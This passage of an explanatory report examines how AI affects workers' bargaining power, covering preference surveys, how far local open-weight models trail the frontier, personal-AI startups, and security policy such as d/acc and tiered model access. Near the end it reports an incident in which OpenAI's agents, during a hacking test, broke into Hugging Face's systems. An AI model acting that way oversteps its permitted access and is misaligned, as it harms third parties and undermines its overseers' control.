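Survey respondents also rated how much human involvement each task would need, from none (level 1) to continuous and essential (level 5). In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common answer was level 3, an equal partnership. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks and judged that about half technically needed less human involvement than respondents had said. The experts also judged that AI could already do most tasks by itself in 16 occupations, including computer programming.

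To see whether investment follows workers' wishes, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in the survey. They report that 41 percent of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate. But the average number of start-ups per task didn't differ significantly between tasks workers wanted to automate and tasks they didn't, so investors seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes rather than favoring tasks workers didn't want automated. Most of the matched tasks were in software development and business analysis, and the comparison leaves out the largest AI companies, which have far more money to spend.

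Building the tools workers ask for wouldn't necessarily keep them needed. If accountants get the data-entry tool they want but demand for their services doesn't grow, firms will need fewer accountants.

More recent surveys still find that people want to stay involved. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which covers everyday life as well as work, trusted human-AI teams (3.43) about as much as human workers (3.41), and AI agents alone somewhat less (3.02). People who trusted AI more also wanted it to do more. In Shao's survey, workers who voiced concerns about AI most often doubted its accuracy or reliability. The wish to stay involved may fade as AI improves if it rests on distrust, but probably won't if people want to make their own creative decisions.

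Anthropic's June edition includes a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, who are disproportionately programmers and managers. Over half hoped that the economy in ten years would offer meaningful work alongside AI, and a similar share wanted AI to take over the tedious parts. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves, and over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year.

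Preference surveys ask people what they want AI to do, but workers may have little say once their employer has chosen a system. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) criticizes the surveys on these grounds, since employees have to work within whatever division of authority their employer has set up.

### What a loss of leverage would look like

In software, where agents are most developed, people are shifting toward delegating work to AI, but the index shows no steady shift in ordinary chat. Employers are hiring fewer beginners, but there is little sign that they can do without experienced staff.

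Fewer entry-level jobs can even give the remaining workers more bargaining power. If firms stop training junior engineers but still need senior ones, senior engineers will become scarcer, which helps them unless AI learns to do their work before the shortage arrives. Some firms are trying to prevent the shortage. HeadTopics describes a law firm where AI had taken over the first drafts that junior lawyers used to learn from. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together.

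Workers can also lose leverage while keeping their jobs. In its January edition, Anthropic considered what various occupations would consist of without the tasks people already give to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket sales and payment collection, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Both would still appear as employed in the statistics, but an employer could train a new ticket seller much faster than a new negotiator.

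The most direct test is what happens when people refuse to cooperate. Five of the 58 companies in *Working with AI* said they had dismissed employees who refused to use AI. These companies evidently thought they could manage without those employees, but individual dismissals don't show whether a firm could manage without a whole department.

Strikes and unexpected absences would provide better evidence of workers' leverage. If a software company's agents stop producing usable work within hours when its engineers are away, the engineers still have leverage, however little code they write themselves. If output holds up for weeks, they have lost most of it, even if the company still employs them all at the same pay. Researchers could already compare how much usable software a company completes during holidays before and after it adopts agents, and how quickly it replaces senior staff who leave.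 Neither the usage index nor the payroll studies measure the effect of absences, because both record people at work.

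## How far AI on personal hardware trails the frontier

An accountant whose employer stops needing her could still work for herself, using AI that nobody can take away from her. She would need a local model, one that runs on hardware she owns. How well she could compete depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) reaching a level of performance and a more accessible model matching it. A model that fits on her computer lags further behind than the best open-weight models, which are too big for an ordinary computer.

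### What fits on a gaming card

To run quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of a graphics card. The memory its parameters need is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 16 GB of memory and fits on a gaming graphics card with 32 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB, the combined memory of about sixteen such cards.

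The card also has to hold the text the model is working on. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, allows about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 2 GB for supporting software. The 32-billion-parameter model still fits. But models that reason at length before answering can average 20,000 tokens, which take about 16 GB and push the total past 32 GB unless engineers can compress them.

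Speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the card can read its memory. A conventional model uses every parameter to produce each token, so the card must read all 16 GB each time. If it reads 1,600 GB a second, it can produce at most 100 tokens a second, and at that rate a million-token job takes almost three hours. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper, but at 80 GB a second the same job takes more than two days.

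Electricity is a minor cost for one card. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a card that draws 600 watts costs 12 cents an hour to run. But eight such cards would draw 4,800 watts, more than an ordinary household socket can supply.

One way to fit a larger model into the same memory is quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. The 32-billion-parameter model would need 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter but only 16 GB at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. Quantization can't go much further, because fitting a trillion parameters into 32 GB would leave only a quarter of a bit for each.

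Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one, so that fewer parameters can do similar work. The Chinese company DeepSeek used output from its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen series with about 33 billion. In Epoch's data, the distilled model scored 62 percent on a test of difficult science questions, while Qwen's own model of that size had scored 47 percent four months earlier.

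A mixture-of-experts model has many groups of parameters and uses only some of them for each token. This reduces how much the card has to read, but not how much it has to store. The table applies the formula to parameter counts from a talk by Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the leading open-weight model in mid-2026.

| Model | Total parameters | Used for each token | Memory at 4 bits | Read for each token |
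|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B (conventional) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen 3.5-397B (mixture of experts) | 397 billion | 17 billion | 199 GB | 8.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 (mixture of experts) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 20 GB |

The larger Qwen model needs almost 15 times as much memory as the smaller one but reads less data for each token, so it could run faster on a machine with enough memory. The technique therefore helps data centers more than it helps someone with one gaming card. Osman says GLM-5.2 can run on a high-end Nvidia workstation or a server with eight professional cards. Anyone who owned such a machine would have complete control of the model, but few people could afford one.

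### The lag on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch reported that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its researchers worked out the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card of each period, which was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 5090. They fitted one straight line to the scores of the best open-weight models within those limits and another to the scores of frontier models, then measured the lag as the average distance between the two lines.

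The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests including those two, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this warning, because users there ask their own questions. The three shorter lags are also not fully independent evidence, since one of the measures includes the other two.

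As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, included no newer estimate for gaming cards, but Epoch's other scores allow a rough one. Qwen 3.5-397B, released in February 2026, scored about as well on Epoch's overall index as OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Osman says that Qwen 3.6-27B, which fits on a gaming card, beat the larger Qwen model within two to three months of the larger model's release. If the smaller model is as good, AI on a gaming card was about a year behind the frontier in spring 2026. The lag may be longer, because the larger model still does better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

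Osman, who runs a company that helps people use AI on their own hardware, predicts that a model running on one 32 GB card will match GLM-5.2 by late 2027. He calls this conservative. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, on the Artificial Analysis index. His prediction would put the card about 20 months behind the frontier.

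He bases it partly on the "densing law", a pattern in tests of 51 open models in which the number of parameters needed for a given performance halved about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model with 40 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion, after 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months. It might take less time because GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which is usually weaker than a conventional model with the same total number of parameters. But the trend may not continue, particularly for work by agents, which the tests didn't cover.

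The $2,500 price is also from 2025, and graphics cards don't always get cheaper with age. Osman said in 2026 that Nvidia's RTX 3090, a card from 2020, was selling for more than its launch price.

### The lag of open-weight models of any size

An accountant who can't afford eight professional graphics cards can run GLM-5.2 on a rented server. She has less control than she would over her own machine, but any hosting company can offer the same model, so no single vendor can withdraw it.

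The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier than those that fit on a gaming graphics card. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. The four-month lag equaled 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

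Epoch's researchers got the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent frontier model that wasn't significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the figure to six months.

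Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap amounts to a lag of almost seven months, so the four-month figure depends on resolving uncertainty in open models' favor.

The measured gap also depends on the test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills and found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on short tasks and by almost seven on long simulated attacks. Open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. AISI warns against applying these figures to other abilities. Epoch's October estimate for hacking is 6 to 7 months. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models trailed by about 7 months.

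In June 2026, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index in *Prediction* and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months throughout. Much of the improvement had been in coding. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

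Estimates also differ in which frontier model they use for comparison. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models take to match the first leading model of each era, such as the first good reasoning model. It finds that this time has halved with each era, to about five or six months for the first capable agents. But frontier models keep improving while open models catch up. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

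Developers can also train on questions like those in public tests. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, so its estimate of the gap may be too low. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of it.

Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but this doesn't measure the lag for personal hardware, because the comparison includes closed Chinese models.

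### What being a year behind costs

A model's absolute capability is what it can do, and its relative capability is how it compares with the models other people are using. A tenant who wants help understanding her lease needs only absolute capability, and a year-old model may explain it well enough. If her landlord uses a newer model to negotiate against her, relative capability matters too.

LM Arena's scores show how a modest disadvantage can become decisive. They work like chess ratings, in which the stronger side's chance of winning is

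p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. In Epoch's August 2025 data, GPT-5 scored 1,461 and the best model for a gaming card scored 1,382. Users would therefore prefer GPT-5's answer about 61 percent of the time, so someone who used the local model for her own questions would often lose nothing. But suppose a client tests both models on 101 unrelated questions and hires whoever uses the model that wins more of them. GPT-5 would then win the contract about 99 percent of the time.

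When AI improves faster, the same lag in months leaves people at a greater disadvantage in what they can do with their own AI. When the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every seven months, a model one year behind could manage tasks about 30 percent as long as the best model could. If the length now doubles every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest, a model one year behind can manage tasks only about 10 percent as long.

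One reply is that, past some level, more capability adds little for many tasks. Suppose each wrong tax return costs an accountant $500, and her local model gets 4 percent wrong while a rival's frontier model gets 2 percent wrong. Her errors then cost $10 more per return than her rival's. If both error rates fall to a tenth of those levels, the difference is $1, which she can offset with slightly cheaper software.

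Buyers might choose the weaker model because it is cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Many customers already seem to find open models good enough. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. They attribute their preference partly to better products built around Fable and largely to differences between benchmarks and real work.

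The reply is convincing for people who use AI, but less so for people who sell work done with it. Once a local model can prepare a simple tax return almost perfectly, the accountant no longer needs a frontier model, but the shop owner can also use a local model instead of hiring her. Cheap, capable AI would make both of them less dependent on AI companies, but it wouldn't give her anything to sell. To keep her clients, she would have to contribute something the models on their computers don't.

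### Computing power and unreleased models

Two people with the same model can still have very unequal power if one can run many more copies. Osman says eight RTX 3090 cards can run about 15 agents at once, each using a 27-billion-parameter model. A large company can run thousands of agents at once.

Extra copies help most when someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a test in which Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, a person who can afford one attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, while an organization that can afford 20 has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^20). Extra attempts also help with finding a faster algorithm or a working drug candidate. They help less with a tax return, because producing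 20 versions doesn't reveal which one is right.

Data centers also use their hardware more efficiently. They can read a model's parameters once to produce tokens for many customers, while a home computer with one user may read them all to produce a single token. A local model can therefore cost more per answer, even though its owner pays no subscription.

If computing power is scarce, rental prices will rise and those who can pay most will have the advantage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Someone who owns a graphics card is protected from rising rents, but scarcity could also make it expensive to buy more cards.

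Published lags also start from a frontier model's release, though its developer has the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues say GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. Adding these delays to Epoch's 6 to 12 months for a gaming card gives about 10 to 19 months between what a developer can use internally and what a person can run at home. The estimates also leave out any models that developers never release for safety or commercial reasons.

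### What keeps open models close, and what could end it

Open models stay close to the frontier partly because companies compete to release them. Chinese developers led for most of 2026, and in October the American companies Nvidia and Reflection released models for businesses to run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Nvidia has a lasting reason to release open models because it sells the hardware that runs them. In November, Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and the French company Mistral released the weights of new models.

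Epoch also credits distillation, better graphics cards and the fact that developers of open models have scaled up training about as fast as their closed rivals. How much open models owe to distillation is disputed. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's output and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains Z.ai's success more simply: the company is very good at its work and has been developing these models since 2021.

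Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is indirect evidence of distillation. It scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 76 percent for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests Moonshot could copy Fable's general and programming skills, but not its hacking skills, because Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks. If so, distillation passes on only what a developer lets customers see, and a model kept for internal use can't be copied this way.

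The lag could therefore grow if leading developers released their best models later or not at all, or made their output harder to copy. It could also grow if export controls left makers of open models with much less computing power, or if governments restricted open releases for security reasons. Companies that publish their models' weights may also stop doing so. Alibaba, which makes the small Qwen models that fit on gaming cards, offers its large Qwen4-Max only as an online service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Osman argues that open models will last only if businesses help pay for them, for instance by buying their own hardware instead of subscriptions.

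Nobody could take back the weights that people had already downloaded. The accountant's model would still sort receipts as well as before, but without new releases, its lag behind the frontier would grow by a month every month.

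## What happened to companies that built AI to assist people

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so having one gives an accountant no advantage over clients who download it too. A model trained on her own way of working would be harder to replace. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded Workshop Labs to build this kind of personal AI, which is adapted to one person's knowledge and preferences and acts on their behalf.

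### From Workshop Labs to Thinking Machines

Drago was chief executive of Workshop Labs and Laine was its chief technology officer. They write that they wanted to keep people integral to the economy by helping them pass on their skills to AIs that those people control. Each AI would serve one person's aims, and that person could verify that it kept their data private. Drago and Laine made the company a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

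In April 2026, Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines Lab, founded in February 2025 by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Drago and Laine write that their mission continues there. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel proposes a similar model and says he isn't sure whether the team is still working on it.

About a year after publishing their essay, two people who believed strongly in the idea chose to pursue it inside a much larger company. Their move is only weak evidence about a small independent firm's chances, because they may have run short of money or customers, or they may simply have received a good offer. Size does help, though. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before releasing a product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, but it has struggled to keep its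 founders. Contrary Research reports that one left for Meta and two more went to OpenAI in January 2026.

### What Thinking Machines has built

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* cites *The Intelligence Curse* and shares its argument from local, unwritten knowledge. Because shopkeepers and chefs keep updating what they know, a model trained on a snapshot of it soon goes out of date. The company concedes that AI needs no help from people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant facts are hidden. By that test, preparing a simple tax return looks much like chess, because the law is published and the receipts are available, but advising a shop owner on whether to sell does not.

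Thinking Machines also argues that a company selling everyone the same model gains by absorbing what makes each customer distinctive, while one selling customization gains when its customers keep their advantages. But the customers it wants to own and tailor their AI are mainly organizations. An accounting firm could keep its advantage over other firms while its accountants lost their leverage over the firm. The company also says that machines should do whatever they can do reliably on their own, so its commitment to human involvement doesn't cover that work.

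Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December, according to the company's *Tinker* announcement. A developer supplies examples and decides how to train the model, and Thinking Machines runs the training on its own hardware. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes this as people training models on their own knowledge and judging them by their own standards. But Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* says Tinker still takes considerable expertise in machine learning, and lists researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley among its users. Customization tools can also serve automation as easily as augmentation. Mantic, for example, uses Tinker to train models that forecast world events automatically, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

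Thinking Machines' most distinctive attempt to keep people involved is a voice and video system it previewed in May 2026. *Interaction Models* argues that people often drop out of AI-assisted work that still needs them because the interface doesn't let them take part. A chatbot takes in no new input while it writes its answer. The new model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and producing 200 milliseconds of output, so it can interrupt a programmer who has just typed a bug, or translate while someone is still speaking. When a question needs longer thought, the model passes the whole conversation to a slower model in the background and keeps talking.

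The company reports that its model responds in 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.57 for the fastest rival, and scores 77.8 on a test of handling interruptions and background speech, where the best rival scores 54.3. On a test of following spoken instructions, it scores 43.4, below OpenAI's voice model, which scores 48.5 at its highest reasoning setting. These tests measure how well the model converses. None of them compares a person using the model with the model alone, so they can't show whether better conversation makes people more useful.

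In July, Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, which the company trained from scratch so that people could "make it their own". Axios reports that the company didn't claim it was the strongest model and was betting that businesses would care more about customization. Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and a version with less than a third of the parameters scored 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). GLM-5.2, which people can also customize, had already scored 51. Willison (2026) found that Inkling's documentation was unusually short for an American lab and included almost nothing about the training data, so people who want to give the model their own values have little information about what they are starting from.

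Later releases have put more emphasis on working without people. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the company trained its November model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and that the model checks its work without being asked. The company listed as a limitation that it hadn't fully optimized the model for conversation. An AI that can work alone for hours is also useful to someone who delegates to it, so the shift isn't a reversal. But it fits the theory that competition pulls even developers who started with other goals toward building autonomous AI.

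The release closest to Workshop Labs' original aim came two weeks later. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open-weight model that takes up about 20 GB and runs on a laptop. The company's researchers used it offline on a flight to build a playable flight simulator. By the company's figures, it completes 48.2 percent of tasks on a coding test, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters. Users can customize it through Tinker and then run it without the company's permission.

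### Two designs for a personal model

Raffel wants a "Colin model" that reproduces his voice, knows his tastes and runs on his own computer. He hopes such models would raise each person's value, because an employer could access someone's model only by working with that person.

Gwern, who argued that tools tend to become agents, makes a more ambitious proposal in *Guardian Angels* (2026). A model would imitate one person's values and preferences closely enough to do most of that person's work and screen their messages for scams. The person would act like a company's board, deciding what is worth doing and answering a few hard questions a day. Gwern regards fast voice interfaces as a distraction, because a model that needs an instant answer from the person should usually have been able to answer the question itself. Thinking Machines is betting instead that people convey their judgment to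 a model best through constant contact.

Both designs start with data. An accountant could gather her emails, her notes on clients and her corrections to drafts, and set aside the most recent ones to test the model. Most people have written far less than Gwern, who has about a gigabyte of text to use. Gwern proposes that the model interview its owner, choosing questions whose answers it can't predict, and suggests that personality and moral values may take only kilobits to describe. The accountant's tastes may take that little, but her knowledge of 200 clients would take more.

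Next comes fine-tuning, which means further training on her data. Changing every parameter of a large model is expensive, so engineers often leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of added ones. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a table of parameters W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. Training adjusts only B and A, in order to reduce

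loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens in her text and p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting what she actually wrote.

The added parameters fit in a small file, but they work only with the model she trained them on. When a better model comes out, she has to train again from her data. The data is therefore worth more in the long run than the trained weights. Gwern's design keeps all the data in a permanent log so that the owner can retrain or upgrade at any time.

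Fine-tuning is better at teaching habits than facts. Gwern notes that models often use a fact less reliably when they learned it through training than when it appears in the prompt, though training on paraphrases and practice questions narrows the gap. For facts that change, such as a client's new address, the program can search her notes and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval. But a search can miss things nobody knew to look for, such as an old email explaining why a client distrusts banks.

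She also has to decide where the model runs. Raffel prefers that she use her own computer, even though models that fit on it are less capable than the best ones. Gwern expects most people not to want to bother running a server, and worries about thieves, relatives and unreliable home Internet connections. The alternative is to rent a server with tamper-proof chips. Before she sends any data, a chip signs a description of the server's software and her computer checks it, which is called attestation. The hosting company then shouldn't be able to read her data, though it could still switch the server off.

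Finally, the model has to keep learning from her. An ordinary chatbot's parameters stay fixed until its developer trains a new version, so an hour spent correcting it may be wasted. Gwern wants the model to train on each correction as it arrives, with some older text mixed in so that it doesn't lose earlier skills. This takes at least three times as much computation as ordinary use. Gwern would also run several models together to see where they disagree, and running three would take at least nine times as much computation as ordinary use. Gwern tells designers to plan for more than $1,000 a month in 2026 and expects the price to fall. An accounting firm could easily pay $12,000 a year for such a system, but many individual accountants couldn't.

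The individual techniques have a better record than the complete designs. Engineers routinely use fine-tuning and retrieval, and capable models now run on laptops. Gwern planned a prototype for summer 2026, aiming to go from less than one good essay a month to as many as three a day. Gwern's impression is that GPT-3 imitated Gwern better in 2020 than a far more capable OpenAI chatbot does in 2026. This suggests that chatbot training makes imitation harder, but it is one writer's judgment.

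Even if a personal model imitated its owner perfectly, that wouldn't show that the owner was still needed. A useful trial would give some accountants an ordinary model and others a personal one, and would also run the personal models without their owners. Personal AI would strengthen the case for augmentation only if the accountants with personal models did better than both those with ordinary models and the personal models alone.

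### Who gains from a worker's captured knowledge

A model that has learned an accountant's unwritten knowledge may make her easier to replace. Suppose she and her model do work worth $120,000 a year to a firm. A general AI service would do work worth $90,000 and cost $10,000, leaving the firm $80,000, so the firm would pay her at most $40,000. Now suppose the firm could keep a copy of her model that did work worth $115,000 at the same running cost. The firm would have $105,000 left without her, so it would pay her at most $15,000.

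Controlling the model protects her from her employer's copy, but not from better general models. If the general service improved until its work was worth $110,000, the most she could charge would fall to $20,000, even if nobody stole her weights. Personal models will raise people's value, as Raffel hopes, only if they stay well ahead of the models anyone can rent.

The accountant would also find it hard to keep control of her model. Raffel recognizes that his proposal must prevent theft, but an employer may not need to steal anything. In the United States, an employer generally owns what its staff write for their jobs, including much of the data the accountant would train on. After a year of using her model, the firm would also have thousands of its answers and could train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. A contract could forbid this and require the firm to delete her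 data when she leaves, but she would have trouble checking whether it complied.

Thinking Machines would reply that a copy of the accountant's model goes out of date, because clients and tax law change and the copy no longer learns from her. This gives her some protection in work that depends on fresh judgment. But the copy could learn from the firm's new records, or from a junior colleague who costs less. And an employer that records its staff's work can capture their knowledge whether or not they have personal models. Refusing to train one wouldn't protect her, so she may be better off having one.

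An employer may also prefer an AI working alone to a person working with one, even if the AI does worse work alone. Raffel suspects that many companies would accept a less accurate AI worker if it was faster and cheaper, and he sees no reason why giving employees local models would change that. Gwern's design addresses speed by having the model ask the person fewer questions as it learns. Her remaining job is to say what she wants, which is essential if the model works for her. But an employer wants the model to pursue the employer's goals, and can state those without her.

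The same tool can also support a worker or monitor her. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson illustrate this by comparing Empowerment Companion, which supports workers, with Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon manages delivery drivers who use their own cars. A personal model needs the kind of detailed record that a controlling employer would want. The log used to train the accountant's model on how she handles a difficult client also shows how long she took and how often she changed her mind. An assistant that watches her screen and points out mistakes could also report them to her manager. If she holds the log, she can use it to improve her work or to show a new client what she can do, but an employer who holds it can use it to set her targets, cut her pay or train her replacement.

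## What security evidence says about broad access

An accountant can run an open-weight model on her own computer without anyone's permission, and so can a criminal. Wide access to capable AI spreads both economic power and the ability to do serious harm, such as attacking a power grid or engineering a disease.

Drago and Laine worry about both such a disaster and how governments would respond. They expect it to make policies possible that are politically impossible today, such as moving all advanced AI into a single national project or letting a global authority decide who may train a model. A government that alone controlled the best AI would have little economic need of its citizens, so one attack could bring about the outcome their plan is meant to prevent. They cite the Soviet state as a warning about temporary concentrations of power, since Marxist theory expected it to wither away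 but it grew stronger under Stalin.

### Building defenses first

Their answer is to build defenses early, so that governments have less reason to restrict access. They borrow this idea partly from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He calls it d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" here means speeding up some technologies more than others.

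Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that free societies do best where defense is easy, because when attack is easy, someone eventually gains lasting power by offering protection. He wants developers to speed up protective technologies, such as air filtering, vaccines and secure software, without giving more control to a central authority, which might itself cause harm. He adds that slowing all technology would benefit anyone who secretly kept developing it.

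Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems people build and use gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore urge societies to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

Drago and Laine's "avert" program applies these ideas to particular threats. One measure is screening orders at companies that make DNA for biologists. Before filling an order, a company can check who the customer is and compare the sequence with those of known pathogens. When Drago and Laine wrote, this screening was voluntary and mostly covered known pathogens. They want governments to require identity checks and companies to use AI to estimate whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic. Screening doesn't require limits on who can use AI, because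 even someone with an unrestricted model at home still has to get the DNA from a supplier.

Computer attacks need no such material, so defenders have to fix the vulnerable systems. Drago and Laine think the biggest technical risk may be old software in organizations with little expertise, especially software that controls physical infrastructure. They propose using AI to rewrite this software with fewer flaws. A water company would still need time after the rewrite to test the new program and switch over without interrupting supply.

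No single defense has to be perfect. If three independent defenses each stop 90 percent of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if the attacks that beat one defense also beat the others, one in ten gets through.

One objection to his first essay that Buterin takes especially seriously is that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before anyone has finished these defenses. He responds with two kinds of regulation, the milder of which makes people legally liable for harm done with AI. He sees advantages in making users liable, because they would then prefer AI that follows their instructions to AI that acts independently. Such a law would favor augmentation as well as safety.

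If liability weren't enough, Buterin would have industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies approved their use each week. In an emergency, withholding approval could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The accountant's computer would keep working, but the three bodies would have the kind of central power that d/acc tries to avoid. Buterin would limit that power by requiring them to approve every chip or none. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces from safety rules, although he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

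### How long defenders have

An adaptation buffer is the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a frontier model and its becoming widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should use this time to prepare instead of trying to stop the spread forever. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She compares this falling cost to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

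Suppose 10,000 hospitals and utilities have software to repair, and specialists can help 1,000 of them a month. If AI hacking capabilities spread widely after six months, 4,000 will still be exposed. Delaying the spread by another four months would protect them, and so would helping about 1,700 a month. Six months is realistic for hacking, given AISI's measurements of open-weight models.

Toner supports modest delays in releasing new capabilities, and she wants better forecasts so that defenders can start sooner. But she doubts that the strategy would cope with several new threats at once, and a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models more dangerous. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. Limits on public access wouldn't have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging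 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### One model, several levels of access

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave selected customers AI capabilities that they withheld from the public. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives much the same reason as Toner: defenders have limited time to prepare, so they should get the strongest tools before attackers use AI on a large scale.

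Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in September with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while vetted people and organizations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for biology and, under a later extension, cybersecurity. On Fable, a monitoring program flags requests that seem related to hacking, and a second AI helps decide whether to block them. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers blocked requests instead. Fable is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which mainly helps defenders, but not to develop ways to exploit them.

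Anthropic based its safeguards on automated tests and expert assessments. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

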